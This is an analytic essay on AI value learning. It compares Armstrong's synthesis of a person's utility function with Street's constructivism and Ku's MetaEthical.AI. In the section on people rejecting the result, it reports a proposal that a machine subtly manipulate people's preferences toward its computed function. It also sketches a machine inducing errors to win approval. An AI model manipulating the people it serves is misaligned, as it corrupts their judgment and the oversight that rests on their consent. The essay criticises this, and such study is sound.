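The value of d could decide something important for a person. Suppose a man's answers give moving abroad an average weight of 10, with a standard deviation of 8, and staying near his parents a weight of 6, with a standard deviation of only 1. The standard method puts moving ahead by 4. With the penalty, the weights become 2 and 5, so staying is ahead by 3. If he wants uncertain preferences penalised with weight 4, the mixture favours moving when d is more than 3 and staying when it is less. These numbers are invented, but any designer who used Armstrong's method would have to choose a value of d,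 and nothing about the man would determine that choice.

Armstrong gives two reasons for always running a standard method first. The first is that people's wishes about the method, their meta-preferences, can conflict, as when someone wants a simple moral system and also wants to preserve the full complexity of human values. The machine has to combine those wishes before it can know which method they recommend. The second is the danger of feedback. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so using it to set the rules for its own assessment could increase its weight. Armstrong would let meta-preferences determine more of their own synthesis if someone found a method that always reached a result and didn't boost some preferences in this way.

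In *A theory of human values*, Armstrong compares his default process to the first sketch of a racing car that an AI will redesign. The sketch has four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and he expects the AI to change a great deal. Strong meta-preferences can replace the default process almost entirely, while weak ones make small changes. He is more protective of preferences about the sort of person one is, because he regards them as key parts of a person's identity. He hesitates to let a person's disapproval of these preferences reduce them to nothing, and suggests making them easier to satisfy instead.

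The 2018 post has a similar structure. The person's values can support or oppose methods of resolving values, and the final result adds up what the methods recommend. But the values can't change how the original method calculated the weight of their votes. Armstrong didn't think this would matter much, because he doubted that many people have strong views about how values should be resolved. He suspected that those who did would mostly be trying to help some particular value. For example, a man who insists that traditional preferences should count double may just want his view of marriage to prevail.

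### Higher-order judgments in Street's account

Street defines a reason by reference to the person's other judgments, and she doesn't sort them into levels. Suppose a woman judges that promises should take priority when they conflict with kindness. Armstrong would have to decide whether this was an ordinary meta-preference or one about the synthesis. For Street, it would be a judgment about which reasons outweigh which, and it would have to withstand scrutiny like any other. It might fail if the woman held more deeply that nobody should let a friend suffer to keep a trivial promise.

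Higher-order judgments don't always oppose lower ones so directly. A teacher may judge that she has conclusive reason to fail a pupil's essay, and also that she can't trust her verdicts on pupils who irritate her. Both could be true, since an unreliable verdict may still be correct. The second judgment gives her grounds to doubt the first, but it doesn't imply that she should pass the essay. Street's depth rule chooses between judgments that conflict about what to do, so it doesn't cover this case. In the last lines of *Applications in Metaethics*, Berker lists conflicts between higher- and lower-order judgments among the cases that will force further changes to Street's account.

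One change to Street's view would be to let the higher-order judgment win. This would bring her closer to Korsgaard, who starts from what people endorse on reflection, but it would also override the desire of a man who longs to paint but was brought up to think painting frivolous. Another change would be to treat the levels alike and weigh judgments only by their strength and centrality. Higher-order judgments would still often prevail, since a single view about prejudice can affect how someone hires, votes and chooses friends. But a person's feeling that she ought to enjoy opera more is also higher-order, and hardly anything depends on it.

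Neither change quite fits the teacher. Her doubt should weaken her verdict without reversing it. Armstrong's procedure does this easily, because meta-preferences lower weights. If the doubt reduces her confidence from 8 to 3, she will still fail the essay unless she finds some merit in it. Street could say that doubt weakens the original judgment and then apply the depth rule as before. This seems a reasonable extension, but Street would also have to say how much a doubt of a given strength weakens a judgment.

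### Whether the default comes from outside

Street's thoroughgoing constructivism allows no standard of correctness except those set by the person's own judgments and by what it is to make a judgment. Armstrong's default weight seems to violate this restriction because a designer chooses it, but that is less clear when we consider how Street would treat a person's views about method.

The depth rule may favour the old commitments of the man who served his church for forty years and lost his faith in a week. Suppose he judges that his most recent convictions should take priority, however much of his life he built around older ones. If Street applies the depth rule anyway, she overrules his own view about how to settle his conflicts. If she lets his view replace the depth rule, she needs to explain why that view wins, when his older habits of mind probably favour loyalty to long commitments.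 The obvious way is to ask which of these two views about method is deeper, but that uses the depth rule to decide whether the depth rule applies.

Street's theory therefore seems to need a starting method, for much the same reason as Armstrong's. She would say that her method is part of what makes reasons *this* person's reasons. If Berker is right that this is itself a substantive claim, the depth rule is a default that Street chose, and needing a starting method is not a fault peculiar to Armstrong's synthesis. Armstrong also fills in details that Street leaves open, such as how much a doubt should count against a preference.

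But d does more than fill gaps. Suppose the man deciding whether to move abroad believes, after careful thought, that preferences which change with the wording of a question deserve less weight. None of his other beliefs conflict with this. By Street's test, his judgment withstands scrutiny, and what he has reason to do should reflect it fully. Under Armstrong's formula, with d = 5 and w = 4, the standard method still has five ninths of the weight, and the result favors moving abroad. The formula counts the default as if it were one of the man's own preferences, although it isn't. This conflicts with the constructivist requirement, and measuring his preferences better wouldn't resolve the conflict.

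Setting d to zero would create a different problem, because even the faintest wish about method would then be followed completely if no other wish opposed it. If a woman idly thought that preferences for round numbers should count triple, her U_H would count them triple. Street's account partly protects against this, because the idle thought would change what the woman has reason to do about her job or her children, and her judgments about those would count against it. Armstrong's d stands in for this opposition, but it stays the same size however much the wish would upset what she cares about.

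A designer could come closer to Street by making d depend on the person. The machine could calculate U_H with and without the proposed change of method to see which of the person's firm preferences the change would overturn. It would then weigh the person's wish for the change against those preferences. If the change overturned none of them, the wish would take effect in full. The designer would still have to choose a rule for the weighing, but that rule would matter only where the person's own attitudes conflict, which is also where Street's account is incomplete.

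When a reader of *A theory of human values* worried that many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences", Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences. Street could accept this adjustment if Armstrong's reason is that such people hold their meta-preferences in ignorance of the facts, a problem he mentions in the same reply. If his reason is instead that the meta-preferences seem terrible to the designer, the designer is applying a standard that the person may not share.

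### Preferences that refer to themselves

Suppose someone wants all simple meta-preferences penalised. That wish is itself a simple meta-preference, so while it has weight, it reduces its own weight. Once it has none, it no longer penalises anything, including itself. Likewise, a wish for complexity in one's values is simple to state, so it could undermine itself.

In the 2018 post, Armstrong avoids the most direct version of the problem by stipulating that no value can endorse or oppose itself, so the wish to penalise simple meta-preferences applies to all the others but not to itself. A reader suggested instead dividing values into levels, with the values on each level applying only to those on the level below, and then adding more and more levels. With only one level, the wish would be at full strength. With a second, the same wish on level 2 would suppress the one on level 1. With a third,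 the wish on level 3 would suppress the one on level 2, and the one on level 1 would return. The result would keep alternating as levels were added, and the reader thought this failure to settle could be a useful way of recognising a contradiction.

Street's original definition contains something very like Armstrong's stipulation, because it tests a judgment against the person's *other* judgments. A woman who judges that no simple principle should guide anyone would not have to apply that judgment to itself. Street could drop the word "other", as Berker recommends, without bringing the paradox back, if she let the strength of a judgment count in its favour but did not let its content count for or against it.

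Armstrong expects some version of logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted, to handle preferences that formally contradict themselves. He worries more that people often reject any set of values because someone else has imposed it, a problem that arises when a machine presents its result.

Some wishes about one's values as a whole cause problems even though they are self-consistent. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Armstrong has the impression that some of its supporters strongly prefer a pure version to one that is 99.99 percent total utilitarianism and 0.01 percent something else. A weighted sum can't satisfy that wish unless all their other preferences have zero weight. Armstrong's agenda excludes the wish anyway, because the wish is about the finished function.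 Street's account can satisfy it. Suppose such a person judges that only welfare gives him a reason, and also that his daughter gives him a special reason. The two judgments are inconsistent, so at most one is true. If the first is deeper, his reasons are purely utilitarian.

A reader of *A theory of human values* raised the related case of the philosopher William MacAskill, who the reader believed wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. The reader asked whether the machine would have to learn philosophy to respect that wish. Armstrong answered that it would most likely produce something whose point MacAskill could see, but which didn't fit together as he would like. That would still meet Armstrong's standard in the 2018 post, which counts a resolution of someone's values as adequate if it avoids disaster by the person's current values and gives every strong value or meta-value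 a strong influence, unless the others point strongly the other way. But it is hard to satisfy a demand for coherence by giving it a strong influence over a result that is otherwise incoherent.

### June Ku's higher-order norms

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, another proposal for deriving an AI's goals from human brains, gives preferences about preferences a much larger role. In the abstract of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, she assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. Her proposal therefore specifies what to compute, but not how to do so in practice. Ku says elsewhere that whole brain emulations (working simulations of brains) would probably also be enough.

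The machine first has to find a decision algorithm in each brain, a description of the brain's workings in terms of beliefs, values and choices. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists what this description must do. Translating a brain state into the algorithm's terms and then letting the algorithm run must give the same result as letting the brain run and then translating. The description should also compress the brain's causal workings, attribute coherent probabilities to the person, and explain as much as possible. It should portray the person as instrumentally rational by the standard of both their first-order utility function, which concerns what to do, and their higher-order ones, which concern what to value or how to decide.

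Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, but Ku's criteria apply to the causal processes inside the brain. The criteria also favour descriptions that make the person rational, which philosophers call charity. In Armstrong's terms, charity is a normative assumption. It also resembles Street's claim that a state isn't a judgment about reasons unless it meets certain standards of coherence. But Ku asks for the best overall fit, so a brain can depart from Street's standards in places and still have values.

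Once the machine has the algorithm, it works out what Ku calls the person's rational utility function, which is the one the algorithm would arrive at if it made better higher-order decisions while avoiding "unrelated distortions of value". Higher-order decisions are choices about what to value, and better ones score higher on the higher-order utility function. Armstrong gives reduced weight to the fear of the woman who wishes she weren't afraid of flying. We can infer from Ku's definition that if her higher-order standards favour having no such fear, the better decision is to give it no weight, however strong it is now. By the same inference, the man who longs to paint could lose his longing unless another of his higher-order standards, such as a wish to be honest with himself, supported it.

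Ku's design therefore gives priority to higher-level preferences, settling a question that Berker says Street leaves open. This would suit someone who has thought about her higher-order views more carefully than the rest of her outlook, but it is riskier for someone who took them from a strict parent. Street could accept Ku's result for a person whose own judgments gave reflection that priority, but making it a rule for everyone would privilege one kind of judgment in advance.

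Much also depends on which distortions are "unrelated". A reader of Ku's summary asked how anyone could measure them. If a woman becomes less generous after a head injury, the change presumably doesn't count, but it presumably does if she has decided that people have been exploiting her. The definition alone doesn't settle whether it counts if she decides this after a week without sleep.

In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI*, another reader doubted that people's basic norms determine their moral views at all closely. The reader thought competition for status had a large effect and might lead many people to want their moral views protected from further change and reflection. Ku agreed that people's actual moral views don't track correct reasoning from their fundamental norms very well, because such reasoning is only one cause of those views. She wants the machine to recover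 the norms behind the views. A one-step hypothetical would record a wish to stop reflecting at whatever strength it had at the time, and Armstrong's default would then limit how far that wish could change the synthesis.

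## When the person changes, objects or holds cruel values

U_H describes a person at or around one moment, and Armstrong sometimes writes the time into the symbol. Street's account doesn't have to specify a time, because a person's reasons change with her judgments, without anyone having to recalculate them. A machine that acts on U_H for years will have to deal with someone who has changed. It may also have to deal with someone who rejects the function, or whose function encodes cruel values.

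### Choosing a moment

A person's preferences can change quickly while they still feel like the same person, so Armstrong suggests averaging U_H over a period. If the period is too short, the function may fit a passing urge, but a longer period leaves more room for manipulation and drift.

Suppose a woman prefers leaving her job to staying by 6 points on the day of a bad meeting, and prefers staying by 1 point on the other 29 days of the month. A utility function based only on the bad day favours resigning. The average over the month is (6 − 29)/30, or about −0.8, which favours staying. But an average over twenty years would include the preferences she had when she was just out of school. If the machine had been advising her throughout, it would also have influenced the preferences it was averaging.

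Street can deal with the bad day without an average, because the woman's judgment after the meeting is probably shallow and her deeper judgments about her work can override it even while she is angry. The two accounts differ when her values change over a longer period. If she gradually comes to value teaching above her old career, then on Street's view she has new reasons, and a machine still using the old function would be acting on reasons she no longer has. The machine could rebuild the function every year, but Armstrong wanted a utility function largely because it would stay the same.

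### Room for moral growth

Many people regard change and moral growth as part of who they are. Armstrong asks whether a machine could respect this without letting their values drift at random. Some growth is easy to accommodate, because people can become more skilled and knowledgeable while keeping the same values. Learning facts can also look like learning values. For example, someone might want to be an anarchist only if anarchism would make humanity flourish most. U_H can contain that conditional preference from the start, so it doesn't have to change when the person learns more about anarchism's effects.

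People also change through their roles and agreements. Someone who does publicity for an anarchist party will argue for anarchism, and he might agree to become more of an anarchist if the party moved towards his views in return. Such changes still serve the values he began with.

Changing the original values is harder. A designer could make people a little less selfish each year, but Armstrong thinks this would be cheating, since everyone would already know where they would end up. The designer could instead let values change freely within limits. Armstrong worries that changing values always reduces efficiency, so people would not use this freedom without some positive pressure to change. He compares growth to what he calls a gratification, a preference about how one achieves something, such as winning a game by a brilliant move. A person might accept a somewhat worse outcome to keep learning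 morally. Armstrong suspects that the synthesis would have to include this wish from the beginning.

He also mentions a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people hand over more and more of their thinking to algorithms until nothing of them remains. All their preferences might be satisfied even though nobody would be left to care about them.

On Street's theory, if a woman judges that she should keep an open mind and that judgment withstands scrutiny, she has a reason to resist a machine that would lock in her values. But the theory has no separate test for distinguishing growth from drift. Whether a man became kinder through reflection or through a blow to the head, his reasons afterwards depend on the values he then has. He can call the change an improvement by his new standards, even though his earlier self could have called it a decline.

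### Reasons seen in hindsight

This makes it hard for people to be right about parts of their own past. Jaeger (2015), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight and the Limits of Humean Constructivism*, considers reasons that people say they had all along but discovered only after their values changed, without learning any new facts. Their earlier standpoint could not have produced these reasons, so on Street's theory there seems to have been nothing to discover.

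Jaeger compares Street with the quasi-realists Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, who try to preserve ordinary talk of moral truth without positing independent moral facts. They use a thin notion of truth, on which calling a claim true adds nothing to making it, so they can call a claim about a past reason true while remaining agnostic about whether the reason really existed. Street argues that this agnosticism is inconsistent with their naturalism. Jaeger replies that she would face the same inconsistency more acutely if she tried to account for reasons seen in hindsight. If she dismisses those reasons instead, he thinks she loses reasons central to moral development.

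Greif makes a related objection using the example of Alex, a former Ku Klux Klan member who deeply regrets his membership. According to Greif, Alex can be right to regret it only if he had conclusive reason not to be a member at the time. On Street's view, he could have had such a reason if he was misinformed about the people he hated, or if he was suppressing strong values he already had, such as kindness. But if he had the relevant facts right and was a racist at heart, nothing in his outlook counted decisively against membership, so on Street's view he had no conclusive reason to leave.

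Greif goes too far in arguing that the same problem prevents people from correctly judging whether to become someone very different. A woman who values honesty has a reason today to refuse a job that would slowly corrupt her, because she makes the choice today. But on Street's theory, she can't say that her corrupt later self would still have a reason to be honest.

A similar reply helps with Alex. His present values can make the harm he did a reason to feel regret and make amends. Greif says that if Alex is only demonstrating his present values, Street would have to explain why regret seems to be about the past. But regret can rest on present values and still be about the past. Street's theory still has the awkward consequence that Alex can't truly say he had conclusive reason to leave at the time.

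U_H can easily represent Alex's regret, since partial preferences can be about history. A function built now would rank worlds where he never joined above the actual one. A function built during his Klan years would be more dangerous. It would omit prejudices based on false beliefs but keep his other prejudices, and a machine maximising it could have an incentive to prevent his conversion. Alex would be protected only if he had also preferred at the time to remain open to change.

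### When the person says no

Armstrong expects that when a machine tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably answer "no". They may object to having the result imposed on them rather than to the result itself. If so, he would class the objection as a gratification. He thinks people's other preferences should stop the machine from forcibly rewriting those people to want U_H.

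He suggests that the machine could work out a first version of U_H and then refine it with the person, which might make them more willing to accept it. He also suggests that, if the designers were confident that U_H was fairly safe, they might want the machine to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it".

A reader asked why anyone would want that. Armstrong answered that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that someone shown their "true" preferences would probably insist on slightly different ones. The reader proposed letting people change U_H in such cases, since they might learn over time that being capricious with the machine didn't serve them well. If they discovered the machine was manipulating them, they would rebel even more and trust it less.

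The reader has the better argument, because a person's agreement is no evidence that U_H is right if the machine produced that agreement. Armstrong designed his short questions to avoid influencing people in this way. Working on the function together takes a long interaction that could also change what the person wants, but at least she knows that it is happening and can argue.

Manipulation creates a further problem for Street. Greif imagines someone with five judgments who wrongly concludes that one of them is mistaken and gives it up. He then makes further errors, giving up another sound judgment and adopting a new one. Different reasons follow from his new standpoint, so what he should do now depends on his earlier mistakes. A machine could deliberately cause such mistakes until the person's approval of U_H withstood scrutiny from their altered standpoint. Street can still object before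 this happens, because most people's standpoint then includes the judgment that they have reason not to be manipulated.

Someone can also reject a result that already withstands scrutiny. Street allows people to have reasons they don't recognise, so a refusal based on ignorance of the facts may be wrong. Refusals by people who know the facts are harder to assess. In Street's example, a smoker also has projects he wants to finish in his seventies, for which he will need good health. Street says he may be underestimating how important his future health is to him. Greif supposes that the smoker understands this, says "To hell with it!" and decides to keep smoking indefinitely. He may be making a mistake by his own standards, or he may have changed them. Greif argues that Street can't distinguish these cases, and therefore can't claim that people ever misjudge the importance of their own values.

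That conclusion is too strong, because two things can differ even if nobody has a reliable test for them, and there would often be evidence of the difference. One outburst probably hasn't changed the smoker's standpoint much if he still saves money for his projects and worries about his cough, but perhaps it has if he cancels the projects and feels no loss. Armstrong's machine could look for the same difference in his mental models, so a theory of what preferences are could supply some of the evidence that Greif finds missing from Street's theory.

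How much a refusal matters also depends on which part of U_H the person rejects. She might be wrong to deny that she has a reason to fly to Rome. But if the machine ranked law above music only to fill a gap in her preferences, she can reject that ranking without denying anything that was true of her. The machine should then accept her correction without trying to change her mind.

### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

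Armstrong distinguishes being wrong from being evil. A bigot's U_H will omit prejudices that depend on false beliefs but retain any that don't. U_H is not meant to be a philosophical ideal. If a philosopher's U_H is more idealised than other people's, this is because the philosopher has strong meta-preferences for ideals.

Street similarly distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes in basic values. According to Greif, she imagines two simple organisms, one that values only survival and one that values only its own death. They find a plant that neither knows is poisonous. The first has a reason not to eat it, and the second has a reason to. Either can be mistaken about the plant, but in Street's words, "any mistakes she makes will, in the end, be on her own terms". Neither organism is mistaken in its basic value, because it has no other value by which to judge that one.

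The ideally coherent Caligula is a human version of the second organism, and his love of torture is not a mistake either. For Street, the truth of a claim about Caligula's reasons also depends on his standpoint, whoever makes the claim. So a horrified bystander who says that Caligula has conclusive reason to stop says something false. But she may have every reason to stop him, since her reasons depend on her own values.

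Walden (2018) explains in *Practical Reason Not as Such* that critics accuse constructivism of producing both too many reasons and too few. It implies that Caligula has a reason to torture, which critics think nobody could have, while someone indifferent to a person on fire seems to have no reason to put out the flames. One defence is that these verdicts seem more plausible once we better understand these people's psychology. Walden thinks this defence works in some cases but can't answer every objection.

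### Pain on a future Tuesday

Street's most detailed defence of this kind concerns an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Street defended it in a 2009 paper, and the philosopher Richard Chappell replied in the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

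Chappell explains that Street distinguishes two ways of imagining the man. In one, he loses his indifference at midnight, when Tuesday begins, and bitterly regrets having scheduled the agony. His earlier self is then plotting against the self who has to live through Tuesday, almost as if another agent took over his body for a day.

The choice of a moment for U_H would make a large difference to this man. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he always gives mild pain on Wednesday a utility of −1, but gives agony on Tuesday −10 when it is Tuesday and 0 on the other six days. A function based on Monday's preferences ranks the agony above the mild pain. If his utilities are averaged over a week, the agony gets −10/7, or about −1.4, so the function ranks the mild pain higher.

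In Street's other version, a man called Indy remains indifferent on Tuesdays too. He feels detached from pain on those days, perhaps because of a strange evolutionary history, like a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. He notices the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. When we imagine him in this detail, his indifference no longer seems obviously irrational.

Chappell objects that Tuesday itself isn't the reason Indy is indifferent to pain. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no way of telling the time, he could notice that he no longer minded the pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His experience is different on Tuesdays, and he may be responding to that difference. To test Parfit's example properly, we need a man who suffers in exactly the same way every day but doesn't care about suffering that he thinks of as happening on a Tuesday.

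Chappell then offers Indy a choice. A machine can make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the suffering, or he can wait until Wednesday and suffer moderately. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he no longer seems reasonable.

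This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man, but it doesn't refute Street's theory. She can accept that a man who chooses the intense suffering is strange and still deny that he is mistaken about his reasons. Chappell's judgment that the man is irrational rests on intuition. But Street's defence was supposed to weaken that intuition, and it does so only by describing someone who doesn't suffer on Tuesdays.

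The same method seems less promising for Caligula. Indy becomes easier to understand because we learn from the details that he avoids suffering much as other people do. More detail about Caligula might explain why he enjoys torture, but his victims would suffer just as much. Street would have to rely on her general argument that no standard of value exists outside his standpoint, and accept that the conclusion is still disturbing.

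### Checks on the result

Armstrong has more ways to avoid serving Caligula. An individual's U_H may be evil, but Armstrong suggests removing the wish to harm others before combining different people's functions. He says there are strong game-theoretical reasons for this, presumably because counting spite would reward people for being spiteful. Designers might also add moral rules, such as human rights, to an individual's function or to the combined one. He leaves all of this outside the agenda.

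In the agenda, most of the protection against bad results comes from the person's own preferences. A bad extrapolation of someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth might favour killing everyone. Nearly all people also have a strong preference against killing everyone, which would push the synthesis away from that result, but Caligula might not have that preference.

Armstrong also wants designers to check U_H from outside. He admits that this seems perverse, because U_H is supposed to synthesize the person's preferences and it isn't obvious what other standard could make it a disaster. But he thinks some concerns don't fit the form of a partial preference. Someone may fear a siren world, which looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but is terrible, or a hellworld too strange for anyone to describe what was wrong with it. Turning such a fear into an ordinary preference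 could leave out what mattered about it, especially when people only partly understand the fear themselves. Designers could express a few of these concerns as global meta-preferences and test U_H against them. They could also run the synthesis in complicated toy environments and see whether it did what they expected.

He suggests a "Last Judge" as a further precaution, someone who can look at the result and veto it. This makes most sense if an error would cost much more than perfection would gain. For example, suppose a good U_H is worth 10, a disastrous one is worth −1,000, and vetoing leaves things at 0. If p is the probability of disaster, the judge should accept only if

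10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p > 0

which requires p to be below about 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but with stakes like these a cautious judge would reject many functions that were perfectly good.

Whether such checks conflict with constructivism depends on what the judge is checking. Greif compares Street's account with an example from Rawls. If people make a series of fair bets, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. There is no separate standard for the result, so nobody can object to it just because one player won everything. But someone could reasonably object that a player cheated or that the bank miscounted the winnings.

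A judge can check U_H for the same sort of error. If a gentle man's U_H ranks killing everyone highly, the synthesis has almost certainly gone wrong, and a veto protects his standpoint. A check can also restore something the synthesis omitted. If the man himself fears siren worlds, Street can count his judgment that they should be avoided as part of his standpoint, even if Armstrong's format can't represent it. Testing U_H against this fear brings U_H closer to what Street requires.

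Suppose the judge vetoed Caligula's U_H because torture is wrong. If she claimed that U_H misrepresented his reasons, she would be using a standard from outside his standpoint, which Street forbids. But she could accept that U_H represented them accurately and still refuse to build the machine, since designers have reasons too and Street's theory doesn't require anyone to help Caligula. Her veto would then be a decision about what to do with U_H and would leave open whether U_H was correct.

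These roles would be hard to keep apart in practice. A judge who sees a shocking result may have to inspect the original preferences to find out whether it came from a mistake in the synthesis or from the person's values. Repeated vetoes could also let the judge, in effect, choose among many possible functions by her own standards, if the designers changed some arbitrary setting and reran the synthesis after each veto. Armstrong warns designers to distinguish their own global meta-preferences from the person's and to notice when they are overriding the person's. He thinks some overriding may be inevitable, since most people have never thought deeply about how to synthesise their preferences.

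### Adequacy and truth

Many different functions could pass Armstrong's checks, because he only requires U_H to be adequate. He expects a real machine to compute an approximation that differs considerably from the ideal U_H, but he thinks it would still avoid terrible outcomes. For example, a machine might consider ending all meaningful human contact because people dislike pain and relationships can be painful. Armstrong argues that since humans can recognize that most people's preferences rule this out, a very intelligent machine could too.

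A reader objected that if the synthesis is separate from the machine that acts on it, the machine's intelligence can't make the synthesis work. Armstrong answered that the machine would have a definition of the ideal synthesis and valid ways of approximating it. Intelligence would then help with the approximation, but the result would still depend mostly on the definition. If the definition omitted something people care about, an intelligent machine might detect the omission and have no reason to correct it. Armstrong said that much of the agenda is an argument for the definition, and that more research was needed.

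Adequacy comes in degrees, and two adequate functions can disagree. For the woman choosing a career, one might rank law above music and the other the reverse. Under Street's test, if the judgment that she has more reason to choose law withstands scrutiny, that judgment is true and the contrary one is false. Berker objected to this link between scrutiny and truth in *Applications in Metaethics*, and Armstrong claims no such link for U_H. He says it would be highly dangerous to treat finding U_H as a process of discovery, because no moral theory gives an effective method for discovering the right function. He adds that some moral realists could still use U_H as a starting point.

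Street's test may settle fewer questions than its connection with truth suggests. Walden describes Igor, a man from a culture of honour who has been insulted. Igor could defend his honour with a challenge, but also with an elaborate practical joke or a stirring speech against revenge. Since the challenge isn't strictly necessary, Street's principle about necessary means doesn't give him a reason to issue it. Walden proposes treating Igor's upbringing as part of the background for working out his reasons. Igor has learned to see situations in a way that excludes jokes and speeches, so for him a challenge is the only means. This would produce more definite answers, but Street would have to let habits that Igor has never endorsed help determine what is true for him.

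The reader who remarked that the machine has no "actual preferences" left to check itself against gave up on truth more fully than Armstrong did. In his view, the task was always to make a best effort to model people as they want to be modelled. He found this liberating but worried about the publicity if he had to begin every explanation by saying that humans have no actual preferences. Armstrong suggested a milder wording, that humans have no actual *consistent* preferences, so the machine will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

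If Street is right, the reader's claim is true of only part of U_H. We can check U_H against the person's judgments together with the facts, and it is mistaken if it implies that the traveller to Rome has no reason to board a plane. Where those judgments settle nothing, as perhaps with law and music, the person has no further preference that the machine could have missed.
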